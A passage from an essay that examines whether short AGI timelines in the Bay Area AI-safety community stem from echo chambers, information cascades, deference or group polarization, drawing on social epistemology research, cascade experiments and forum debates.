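Other evidence counts against an echo chamber. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, said that effective AI agents were about a decade away. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that this had surprised many people there because Karpathy is "someone they listen to". If so, respected engineers don't automatically lose credibility by predicting a late date. The same sceptic complained that the community had mostly ignored a post by Toby Ord on how expensive further progress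 would be, although everyone there respects him. In an echo chamber, a trusted insider should get a hearing, so the neglect of Ord's post seems closer to the problem of an epistemic bubble.

### When distrust is reasonable

Every expert community discounts some outsiders. Doctors don't reconsider vaccines whenever a stranger objects to them. Nguyen regards echo chambers as corrupted versions of habits we can't do without. None of us can check for ourselves that antibiotics work, so we rely on medical boards, journals and hospitals to tell us whom to believe. We also use shortcuts to decide whom to distrust. Nguyen, for example, would discount anyone's views on social and moral questions if they supported therapy to change people's sexual orientation. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people around them. Nguyen thinks distrust goes wrong when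 a community applies it to outsiders "solely on the basis of their being outsiders".

Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that people can build an echo chamber without making any mistake in reasoning. Since we can't work everything out alone, we need peers, people whose judgement we treat as roughly as good as our own, and we have to identify them ourselves. If I think the evidence supports a claim, I must also think that someone who saw similar evidence and rejected the claim is less likely to be a good judge than someone who accepted it. I will therefore tend to choose peers who agree with me, and their agreement will make me more confident. People who disagree with me on many issues will start to look like "anti-peers", who are wrong more often than chance.

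An anti-peer's disagreement should make you *more* confident. If you put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, and a critic who has been right on only 40% of similar yes-or-no questions tells you it isn't coming by then, your estimate should rise to 69%.

The calculation depends on where the 40% comes from. The figure is fair if it comes from questions that events have settled. If it comes from open questions, on which the insider marked the critic wrong for disagreeing, the insider is using their own opinion as evidence for itself. Disagreements about AI are also correlated. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2035 will probably also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, and that governments should prepare for mass unemployment now. An insider may count these as three errors when they all come from one disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

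Begby's defence is meant for politics, where people disagree about values as well as facts and opponents may be trying to mislead. Begby contrasts politics with Francis Galton's county fair, where visitors guessed an animal's weight and it made sense to pool everyone's guesses. AI timelines fall between the two, because the date of AGI is a question of fact but the people arguing over it also disagree about regulation, money and which harms matter most. The defence is therefore stronger for an insider who distrusts a critic's advice on AI policy than for one who ignores the critic's median date for AGI.

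Even where the defence succeeds, people who reason well can still be wrong. Proving that every researcher in Berkeley reasons well would not prove that AGI is near. *What's so bad about echo chambers?*, a 2023 paper in the philosophy journal Inquiry, describes Guinevere Turner, who grew up in a closed commune. Its leader told the children that a UFO would take them to Venus on January 5th, 1974, and they sat up all night listening for it. All the evidence available to Turner supported her false belief. Levy's *Echoes of covid misinformation* similarly argues that echo chambers are not to blame for the split between conservatives and liberals over the pandemic, even if they helped cause it.

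### Whether a reliable echo chamber does harm

*What's so bad about echo chambers?* describes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that critics of echo chambers should worry about the content that circulates in them, not their structure. In Lackey's view, someone who reads only reliable climate scientists will form mostly true beliefs about the climate, and adding a climate change denier for balance can only put those beliefs at risk.

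Lackey also argues that people who repeat a claim add some support to it unless they trust its source blindly. If 200 people share a newspaper's report, for example, their agreement supports it somewhat, provided that each has a view of how reliable the newspaper is, watches for contrary evidence and takes responsibility for passing the claim on.

The Inquiry paper defends the opposite conclusion, that every echo chamber does some harm, including those that spread the truth. It calls this the "reasons-undermining" view. Suppose someone correctly believes that humans are changing the climate but has never seriously engaged with a denier's claim that ocean cycles explain the warming. They have good reasons for their belief, but none that answers this objection, so they can't explain what is wrong with it and may give up a true belief when they meet a clever version of it. They have also lost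 a chance to understand the subject better, though the view doesn't imply that their belief was unjustified or that they had a duty to study every critic.

An obvious reply is that this person would learn more from another book of climate science than from deniers' blogs. The paper answers that people outside an echo chamber can weigh up that choice for themselves, whereas the structure of an echo chamber determines it for its members.

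Lackey's standard is harder to apply to AI timelines than the reasons-undermining view. We know which climate sources are reliable, but we won't know for certain which sources were reliable about AGI until it arrives or fails to. Until then, the best substitute is sources' accuracy on nearer-term questions. Under the reasons-undermining view, we can check today whether insiders can answer a particular objection. A group that studies its critics carefully and explains to its members exactly where each argument fails is not an echo chamber on this view, however united its members are. The forum readers who went through McLean's list of the field's mistakes point by point were doing roughly this. The commenter who wouldn't update even slightly on the views of thousands of researchers came closer to what this view calls an echo chamber.

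### Track record or disagreement

The most useful question about a community's distrust is whether it follows people's track records or their disagreement. Insiders usually think that the people who disagree with them also have bad records, so the cases that help answer it are sceptics whose past forecasts about AI did well and allies whose forecasts missed. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. When the six months were up, he said that this was true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with, then clarified that it held on many teams but not everywhere. An insider who would dismiss a professor after a miss of that size should also trust Amodei's next date a little less.

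A second test is to apply the community's stated reasons for distrusting outsiders to its own members. If surveyed researchers' answers should be dismissed because they change with the wording, someone should ask the people who work at Constellation the same differently worded questions. "Hasn't thought about it enough" is as good a reason to ignore a new arrival who repeats a mentor's median forecast as it is to ignore a professor.

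Researchers could measure the effect directly by showing insiders a forecaster's career and past results, giving half the insiders a median date of 2029 and the other half 2060, and asking how far they trust the forecaster. By Begby's argument, some loss of trust at the later date is reasonable. For example, an insider might be 80% sure of AGI by 2035 and think a forecaster is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If the forecaster predicts that AGI won't arrive by 2035, the insider should lower the chance that the forecaster is a good judge from 50% to 39%. If insiders typically lowered it to 5%, they would be losing far more trust than the disagreement justifies.

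Another useful question to ask insiders is which outsider's disagreement would change their forecast, and what that person would have to say. Insiders who can't think of anyone have probably stopped listening to outsiders.

### Sceptics who see a religion

Sceptics discount insiders too, often by comparing them to religious believers. The New York Times used the term "techno-religion" in a headline in 2025. That December, the forum sceptic who was struck by the reaction to Karpathy complained of "eschatological arguments based on fake graphs and gut intuition" (eschatology is the study of the end of the world). The sceptic also asked, "What's the base rate of millennialist views being correct?" and suggested 0.00%.

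Many movements have predicted that the world was about to be transformed, and their failures are a good reason to be careful with the next such prediction. But the success rate depends on what AGI forecasts are compared with. It is zero for prophecies of the end times and well above zero for engineers' predictions about machines they are already building. The failed prophecies were also made by other people. AI forecasters have their own records, which a sceptic can examine rather than distrusting them for resembling a sect.

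The comparison would be stronger if belief in a near AGI worked as a closed system. In *Extreme Beliefs and Echo Chambers*, Malcom and Ranalli describe how a central belief can both deflect counter-evidence and hold a group together. Someone who thinks that alien lizards secretly rule the world can take a news report to the contrary as evidence that the lizards control the news. Malcom and Ranalli also note that rarity alone doesn't make a belief extreme, since only 4% of Americans call themselves atheists and few people would describe atheism as extreme. Forecasts with dates are easier to refute than claims about secret rulers, and Kokotajlo's group has published several revisions to its forecasts. But the commune's trip to Venus also had a date, so a date alone doesn't show that a belief is open to counter-evidence. That depends on what believers do when the date passes, and whether they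 would have accepted their new reasons beforehand.

The forum sceptic also practised preemption, by telling readers how believers would respond when the AI investment bubble burst. Some would reinterpret events to claim they had been right all along, perhaps by saying that AI was on course until safety measures held it back. Others would push their dates back a few years, as Elon Musk has repeatedly done with self-driving cars. People may well do both. But a reader who fully accepts the warning will consider any forecaster stubborn for keeping a date or evasive for changing it. The sceptic recognised part of this problem, conceding that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with a later date and that it is hard to say when reasonable adjustments become the same mistake repeated.

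McNamee calls warnings about AI's threat to human existence "hype", a word that discredits the speaker by pointing to a motive. Butzer quotes Begby's general form of the retort: "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?!" This is a fair reply to a chief executive who is raising money, but it has much less force against a safety researcher who wants the industry to slow down.

Some sceptics do better on the first test. In 2023 one academic critic of effective altruism criticized its members for deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, citing his "track record of bombastic and inaccurate predictions". Anyone can check that charge against his predictions. The critic also complained that many of the movement's main texts are by young authors without advanced degrees. This is a weaker reason for distrust, because it would also apply to a young author whose forecasts had all come true.

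In the replies to the December 2025 post, the sceptic and readers argued over how to interpret a survey of AI experts, but nobody in that exchange suggested that the experts' views didn't count. The sceptic had cited the survey because 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One reader agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI was, but thought the post far too confident. This reader argued that experts who answer "unlikely" may still see more than a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify working on AI risk. Another pointed out that people mean very different percentages by "unlikely", and the sceptic replied with the survey's exact wording.

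## The view that people copied one another

A community can hear every argument for a late AGI, respect the people who make those arguments, and still settle on an early date for very little reason. This can happen simply because each person gives sensible weight to what earlier people decided. The process is called an information cascade, and later choices in it add no new information.

### How two people can decide for a thousand

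Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see what everyone before them chose but not the clues behind those choices. In one of the paper's examples, a journal referee learns that two other journals have rejected a paper and leans towards rejecting it too, even though the earlier referees may have had only slight doubts.

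Suppose that researchers in Berkeley decide one after another whether to quit their PhDs because AGI is coming by 2035. Each initially puts the chance of this at 50% and has a private clue, such as a conversation with an engineer, that is right 70% of the time. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose also that AGI is in fact coming by 2035, so quitting is the right choice.

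1. Ana decides first and follows her clue. If it points to AGI by 2035 she quits, and otherwise she stays.
2. Ben can work out Ana's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with it, he does the same as her. If not, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ana and Ben have both quit, Chloe quits too, whatever her own clue.
4. Dev realises that Chloe would have quit anyway, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the position that she was in, and he quits as well. So does everyone after him.

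Ana and Ben have a 59.5% chance of both quitting. Ana has a 70% chance of getting a correct clue and quitting. Ben then quits if his clue is also correct (70%) or if it is wrong and he quits anyway on a coin toss (15%), and 70% of 85% is 59.5%. By the same reasoning, they have a 19.5% chance of both staying, which starts a wrong cascade. In the other 21% of cases they make opposite choices, and Chloe decides as if she were first.

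| People who have decided | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of cascades end up wrong, however many people join them. A researcher who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others barely helps. If 21 researchers had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have had a 97% chance of being right.

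Nobody in this example reasons badly. After watching two people quit, Chloe should put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 75%. If her own clue is evidence against this, she should lower her estimate to 57%, which is still a reason to quit.

The share of wrong cascades depends partly on what undecided people do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research on these models. In the review's basic model, undecided people follow their own clue instead of tossing a coin, so their choices reveal more about their clues. When clues are right 70% of the time, this cuts the share of wrong cascades from 25% to about 16%.

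The review also explains how a better-informed leader can leave a crowd worse off. Suppose that Ana's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. If Ben's clue disagrees with Ana's, he no longer faces a tie, because hers is slightly more reliable. He therefore copies her, and so does everyone after him. The whole crowd is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when Ana's clue was only as reliable as everyone else's.

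Something similar happens when getting a clue takes effort. Even if the effort is small, Ben doesn't look for one, because a clue that contradicted Ana's choice would only leave him undecided. Nobody after him looks either. Forming an independent impression of AI timelines can take weeks of reading, so, unsurprisingly, many people adopt someone else's.

A cascade is also easy to break, because people in it can work out how little evidence it rests on. Suppose someone publishes one more clue, no more reliable than anyone else's, that points to later AGI. Everyone's confidence falls from 75% to 57%. The next person whose private clue also points to a later date is only 36% confident and stays in their PhD. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fads and fashions can reverse suddenly. It would also explain the change of mood between 2017 and 2020 that puzzled Garfinkel,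 if that change happened.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model on people. In each round, six subjects guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each subject heard all the earlier guesses and saw one draw in private, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Subjects earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they were possible.

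However, the subjects copied one another less than the model predicts. When a subject's own draw contradicted the cascade, they went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, which looks like error.

These small departures matter more in a longer line. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people. Under the standard model, nearly all of these should have ended in a permanent cascade, but only 25 (8%) had a cascade that formed and lasted to the end. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. Groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse.

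Cascades tended to correct themselves because the people who broke them usually had contrary evidence. In 84% of breaks, the person's private draw had contradicted the cascade, so later subjects could learn something from the break even though they couldn't see the draw.

If these results carry over to Berkeley, a mistaken consensus based only on copying shouldn't last for years, as long as new people keep arriving with their own evidence and some of them speak up. But cascades were easier to break in the experiments than they are in real communities. Subjects who broke one risked only a small payment, while someone who doubts short timelines in front of a future employer may feel pressure to conform. Each subject also got a fresh draw, whereas newcomers to AI safety often start with the same reading list.

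### Forecasts reveal more than decisions

The standard model fits AI timelines poorly in one respect. The people in it make yes-or-no choices, which hide most of what they know, whereas forecasters can give probabilities. If Ana says 70% instead of simply quitting, Ben will say 84% if his clue agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't. Everyone after him can tell which clue he had, so no evidence is lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that when choices respond to every small change in belief, cascades do not start and a long enough line of people learns the truth.

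A full timeline, with a probability for each year, reveals even more than a single percentage. Many forecasters also publish their reasons. If everyone in the Bay Area did this, a cascade would be very unlikely to start.

In practice, much of this detail gets lost. People at a party say that someone has "short timelines", which reduces a distribution to one of two labels. A forecaster whose evidence moves their median from 2033 to 2034 will probably still say "the early 2030s". The most visible signs of what people believe are often decisions, such as leaving a university or funding one project instead of another, and an observer can learn little from these about how sure the person was.

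A precise scale does not always keep people from copying a wrong answer. The review describes a model that Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, in which people can choose any point on a line but gain nothing unless they choose exactly the right one. The whole crowd can still settle on a wrong point. Forecasters who expect credit only for naming the correct year have a similar reason to repeat a popular year rather than name one between it and their own estimate.

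Reasons also get lost as people pass forecasts on. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that people often don't give all the reasons for their choices, "especially reasons that they have acquired from others". A reader who replied to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The reader talked to a couple of those trusted people, who said that other smart people were saying it and that the claim had come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

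The dozen opinions had all been copied from Hassabis. But the reader also recalled that Hassabis was right, and that what he predicted happened about a year later. The people who copied him held a true belief that they could not have explained.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People in a true cascade know that most of the others are copying. Chloe never becomes more than 75% sure, however many people she sees quit, because she knows that only the first two choices were informative. Real people often miss this and treat each repetition as new evidence.

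In an earlier example, five people each expected AGI by 2032, and their opinions, if independent, would together raise your estimate from 20% to 89%. If four of them had adopted the fifth person's view, you would have only one independent opinion, and your estimate should rise only to 33%. If you didn't know about the copying, you would still raise it to 89%.

Someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2032 because "everyone here thinks so" is double counting. In the models that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, people who overlook copying in this way become more confident as the crowd grows, and can end up sure of something false. A consensus that rests on double counting should therefore be hard to shift, unlike a true cascade, which should collapse at the first good counterargument.

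Double counting can distort forecasts even when everyone states an exact date. Suppose four forecasters have independent impressions of 2030, 2038, 2042 and 2050, which average 2040. They speak in turn, and each announces a date halfway between their own impression and the average of the dates already announced.

| Who speaks first | Dates they announce | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster with the earliest date | 2030, 2034, 2037, 2042 | 2036 |
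| The forecaster with the latest date | 2050, 2046, 2043, 2038 | 2044 |

The same four impressions produce averages more than eight years apart, depending only on who spoke first. The first forecaster's impression counts again in every later announcement. The forecasters also seem to agree more than they do, because their announced dates span 12 years while their impressions span 20.

Statisticians can measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as accurate as the crowd's. For *n* equally accurate forecasters, where the errors of any two have correlation *r*, it is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about two.

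| Correlation between errors | Effective size of 20 forecasters | Effective size of 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding forecasters helps little when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts, or even a hundred thousand, is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

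The correlation here is between people's *errors*, which is different from how much they agree. Twenty forecasters might all say 2032 because each found separate good evidence for it, while people who have never met may make the same error because they all extended the same trend line. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives, but a researcher could estimate it from questions that resolve sooner, by checking whether people in the same circle tend to err in the same direction.

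### The accusation in Berkeley

Since at least 2019, people have accused the timeline community of spreading short timelines for bad reasons. A LessWrong post from that year described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build AGI even sooner. The writer reported that a colleague called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. The writer argued that "people are being duped into believing a lie", but added that most of them were not consciously lying to one another and that AGI might still come within 20 years.

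Most of the post is about motives. Promising quick results attracts money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. Fear of a rival attracts money too. When Japan launched an ambitious AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists overstated the threat to get more support from the US government, according to colleagues who admitted it privately a decade later.

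These motives would make copying more dangerous. In the standard model, the first people to choose act honestly on their clues, so a cascade is more likely to be right than wrong. If the first people to announce a date stood to gain from naming an early one, everyone who copied them would copy a biased forecast. The post gives examples of people who had such motives, but little evidence of how much those motives changed anyone's timeline. Even a reader who found the post very helpful thought it did not support its hypothesis very well.

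The charge of copying is clearer in the discussion that followed, which continued after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. One commenter saw a "short timelines 'bug'" in Berkeley's rationalist scene. The commenter wrote that short timelines had become something like the default there without strong public reasons for them, and that most people who found them plausible did so "mainly as the result of a social proof cascade". Social proof means treating what other people do or believe as evidence of what is right. The commenter added that some of the people whose opinions others trusted did not explain their reasoning because they worried about revealing sensitive information.

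One reply was that there was now a decent public argument that developers had a good chance of reaching AGI simply by using ever more computing power, and that people could judge this argument for themselves.

Another participant doubted that the cascade had happened, and said they knew nobody who held short timelines only because others did. The people they knew with short timelines had either thought about the question a lot and built detailed models, or got very excited about GPT-3 and other recent progress. The participant wrote that those who liked to defer "pretty much all have medium or long timelines", because that was the respectable thing to think.

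Both sides were describing their acquaintances, and they may have known different people. Someone who goes to a lot of house parties may meet many more people who have copied a date than someone who spends their days with professional forecasters. People who got excited about GPT-3 are also hard to classify. Unlike Chloe, they were responding to real evidence, but it was the same evidence, so if GPT-3 was misleading, they were all wrong.

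The reply is right that people who defer to others will adopt whatever view is respectable at the time, which can favor long timelines as easily as short ones. Critics of short timelines tend to overlook this.

### Whom people said they followed

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the results of a survey meant to find out who was copying whom. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves to show that they relied on their own independent impression.

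The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone below these four. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall pattern stayed the same.

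Counting names overstates how many separate sources there were, because some of these people relied on similar assumptions and arguments. Clarke therefore grouped them:

| Group | Whom it includes |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bio Anchors", Cotra's forecasting model |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky and the institute itself |
| Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo alone |
| Inside view | Respondents who relied on themselves |
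| Everyone else | All other answers |

Three of the five most popular forecasters fall into the first group. A respondent who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have felt that three experts had independently agreed, although their views rested partly on the same arguments.

Clarke had earlier suspected that everything the community knew about timelines came from about ten people, and the results only partly support this. People named a wider variety of forecasters than Clarke expected, and more people relied on themselves. But Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular forecasters were deferring to the leading ones, which would mean there was more copying than the answers show.

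The number of people who said they relied on themselves is probably too high. Clarke thought that such people might have been keener to answer the survey, because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A reader suggested that the survey had measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Another forum user could not remember answering that they relied on themselves, but thought they probably had. They admitted that at the time they mostly had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and strong intuitions that came partly from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs".

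The survey has other weaknesses. Anyone who saw the forum post could take part, so the 91 respondents were probably not typical even of forum users. Clarke did not ask how much weight they gave to each person. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as deferring and what counted as an independent impression, so someone who had spent an hour reading Cotra's report could reasonably have named either Cotra or themselves.

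Cotra's popularity is some evidence against the view that copying made the community's timelines short. The forum user who admitted to picking up beliefs from others remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away. If the user remembered correctly, someone who adopted Cotra's date in 2022 would have expected to wait at least 18 years. This fits the claim that people who defer tend to have medium or long timelines.

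By late 2025 the respectable view seems to have changed. According to *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a LessWrong post by Tsvi, most of the money and effort spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI rests on a presumption that AGI is less than a decade away. Tsvi thinks this consensus is somewhat overconfident and "somewhat unreal", because fewer people have reached it for themselves than it appears. The same habit of deferring would now lead people to short timelines. The survey can't confirm this, because respondents took it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both the forecasts and the best-known forecasters may have changed since.

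Copying can explain why people in one place hold similar views, but not why those views favour an early date. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled "localized conformity", such as teenagers taking drugs at one school and refusing them at another. In their model, which school ends up with which behaviour is mostly luck. By that reasoning, forecasters in Berkeley could just as easily have settled on 2070. Explaining why they didn't requires something besides copying, such as that the first people to speak already believed AGI would come early, or that they had good evidence that it would.

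Deference is easiest to see when opinions change without any new argument. One critic of the community's deference to Yudkowsky cited a post in which he said humanity was virtually certain to die soon. According to the critic, the post caused a big reaction even though it had no substantial new arguments, and a similar post by someone else would not have caused one. However, a big reaction doesn't prove that people changed their forecasts, and the post was about the danger of AI rather than when it would arrive.

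A reader of Clarke's original post suggested a better test. Researchers could ask people for their probability of some claim about AI, tell them what somebody else thinks, and ask again. For people with no prior evidence on the claim, the reader proposed comparing the second answer with the result of multiplying their original odds by the other person's. Under this rule, someone at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) who hears 67% (2 to 1) should move to 2 to 3, or 40%. If forum users typically moved to 67%, they would be copying the other person's estimate rather than combining it with their own. Researchers could also vary whether the other person was an AI expert, a professor in another field or a layperson, which would show whose estimates people copied.

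### How to defer

The easiest remedy is for people to say whom they are deferring to, which doesn't require them to stop deferring. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* gives example answers, such as that you defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into her model and got 2030. If twenty people say "2032" and all add that they got it from Alice, a listener can count that as one estimate.

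Tsvi recommends the same thing, partly because he regrets not doing it himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, he would explain how it might help make AI safe. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and then given the explanation if he wanted to. Tsvi thinks the community put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI, because so many people were following Yudkowsky and few of them said so. He also complains that when people don't name their source, critics are left attacking "an amorphous unaccountable ooze" instead of arguing with a particular person.

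This remedy depends on people knowing where their beliefs came from. You may truthfully say you got your 2032 forecast from Bob without knowing that Bob got it from Alice. People may also be reluctant to answer. The reader who traced a rumour back to Hassabis had spent a year asking people who they deferred to, and reported that they usually didn't say.

A more demanding remedy is for people to publish their independent impressions. Cascade theory gives a good argument for this. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the benefit of isolating some of the first people to decide, whom they call "sacrificial lambs", so that their choices reveal what they know. In the PhD example, if the first 21 researchers decided alone, each would have a 30% chance of being wrong instead of about 25%, but everyone after them could follow the majority and be right 97% of the time.

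One AI safety writer made a similar argument against deferring to superforecasters about AI. The writer thought people should speak from their own understanding, even if this makes what they say less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from it. When everyone constantly adjusts to everyone else, the group has fewer new ideas, and people end up with beliefs they can't justify as clearly as whoever first held them. A reader replied that thinking for yourself doesn't guarantee independence, because the people around you influence which counterarguments you look for and which facts you take seriously. In the terms of the earlier table, publishing independent impressions lowers the correlation between errors but doesn't eliminate it.

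A forecaster who publishes only an independent impression also leaves out the useful view they would reach after considering other people's. If you think AGI will arrive in 2030 and most people you respect say 2045, you probably shouldn't empty your pension. The same reader suggested arguing from your own view while acting on one that gives some weight to other people's. Forecasters can do this openly by publishing two dates, one before and one after taking account of what others think. This takes only a few extra words, and it lets readers combine the independent dates without double counting.

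Publishing both would also make track records fairer. A participant in the argument over Yudkowsky pointed out that judging people by their past accuracy favours those who report blended forecasts over those who report their own thinking. The community then starts deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and people with original ideas lose influence.

Some writers have even questioned whether forming an independent impression is worth the effort. One LessWrong user asked what the odds were of doing better than Kokotajlo or Cotra, who had spent thousands more hours on the question. The user half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. If every newcomer did this, the community's forecasts would at least reflect six people's thinking rather than only the most popular person's. But the user later rejected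 the idea, partly because people who defer blindly can't revise their forecast in light of new evidence until the forecaster does.

The hardest disagreement is over how much deference anyone can avoid. Tsvi argues that nobody can become an expert on most of the questions that matter to them, so everyone will defer to others on many of them. Wei Dai, who had argued against parts of Yudkowsky's strategy for years, objected that this doesn't excuse people who planned to spend their whole careers on the dangers of AI, because they could have read Yudkowsky's work, looked for what he had missed and formed their own judgement first. Dai thought several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time, including the belief that a small team could win the race to build AI while making it safe.

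Tsvi replied that even one of these questions could take a career, and that a young person new to the field certainly can't master them all. He had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. He thinks people can choose only "which things you invest in undeferring in what order".

Whether it is reasonable to borrow an AI timeline depends on the person's job. An engineer who builds tools for inspecting AI models can use someone else's date and say where it came from, since the work would be much the same if AGI were due in 2032 or 2040. A grant-maker who turns down five-year projects because they expect AGI in three years has much less excuse for borrowing a date, and so does anyone whose published forecasts other people are likely to copy.

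## The view that discussion made groups more extreme

Group polarization could explain why forecasters in the Bay Area settled on an early date for AGI rather than a late one, which copying alone cannot explain. If the first forecasters there expected AGI fairly soon, years of discussion could have pushed their dates earlier still, even if none of them deferred to the others.

### What counts as polarization

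Group polarization happens when a group's average opinion is more extreme after discussion than before, in the direction the group already leaned. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues place opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measure how far the group's average moves towards the end it started nearer to. A group whose average probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 70% to 78% has polarized by 8 points, as has one whose average falls from 30% to 22%. A group whose average falls from 70% to 64% has moderated.

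"Polarization" here means that a single group moves to an extreme. If five people with estimates between 50% and 90% all settle on 70%, they now agree but have not polarized. People also use the word for two camps growing apart, and *Knowledge through social networks* warns that the two meanings often conflict.

A group's average can shift without anyone adopting a more extreme view than any already in the group. If four people say 80% and a fifth says 20%, the average is 68%, and it rises to 80% if the fifth person comes to agree with the others. For discussion to have created unusually early AGI dates rather than just spread them, some people must have ended up with earlier dates than anyone had at the start.

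The experimental results also may not fully apply to dates, because most of the experiments used scales with a built-in middle, and there is no neutral year. A group with a median date of 2031 might put the chance of AGI at 30% by 2028 and 70% by 2035, so it leans towards "no" on 2028 and "yes" on 2035. If discussion pushes both estimates away from 50%, to 20% and 80%, the group becomes more certain, but its median could stay at 2031. Such a group leans early only in comparison with other people, such as forecasters in general.

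### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961, James Stoner, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that discussion led groups to take more risks. Most people who studied committees had thought that they compromised and so avoided risks. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes how Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure job for life could join a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to choose the lowest chance of the company proving sound at which the person should move. They answered alone, reached a unanimous answer in a group, and then answered alone again.

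Twelve of the 13 groups took more risk than their members had favoured beforehand. In the final private answers, 39% of people had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution and 45% had not moved.

Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but some dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to get married, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Discussion was strengthening people's existing leanings. When researchers looked at Stoner's data again, they noticed that the largest shifts towards risk came on dilemmas where people already strongly favoured it, and that opinions hardly moved on dilemmas where people started near the middle.

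Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in 1969. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* describes their experiment, in which 140 students discussed the French president Charles de Gaulle and then Americans. The students' favourable view of de Gaulle and unfavourable view of Americans both became more extreme.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, brought this research into law and politics, applying it to juries, courts, political parties and internet forums. Ten years later, in *Going to Extremes* (2009), he reported that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries had found the effect.

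Some of this work concerns probabilities, which are closer to AI timelines than dilemmas about jobs are. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes a group judging, on a scale from zero to eight, how likely a product is to sell a certain number of units in Europe next year. If the median answer before discussion is six ("more probable than not"), the group will usually settle on seven ("overwhelmingly likely"), and if it is three, the group will usually settle on two. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarizes 11 experiments, mostly from West Germany, which included probability estimates as well as attitudes to risk. Almost all found polarization.

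But experiments usually last one session, whereas people in Berkeley have been discussing AGI for years. Sunstein suspected that a group meeting every month would move further each time, until its members held views none of them could have accepted at the start. In 1999 he knew of no study that had tested this, and he could only guess that groups stop polarizing when newcomers or new facts interrupt them.

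### Liberals in Boulder, conservatives in Colorado Springs

The best-known test of discussion among like-minded people took place in Colorado. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They divided them into ten groups of about six, each from a single city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on each issue. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after each discussion.

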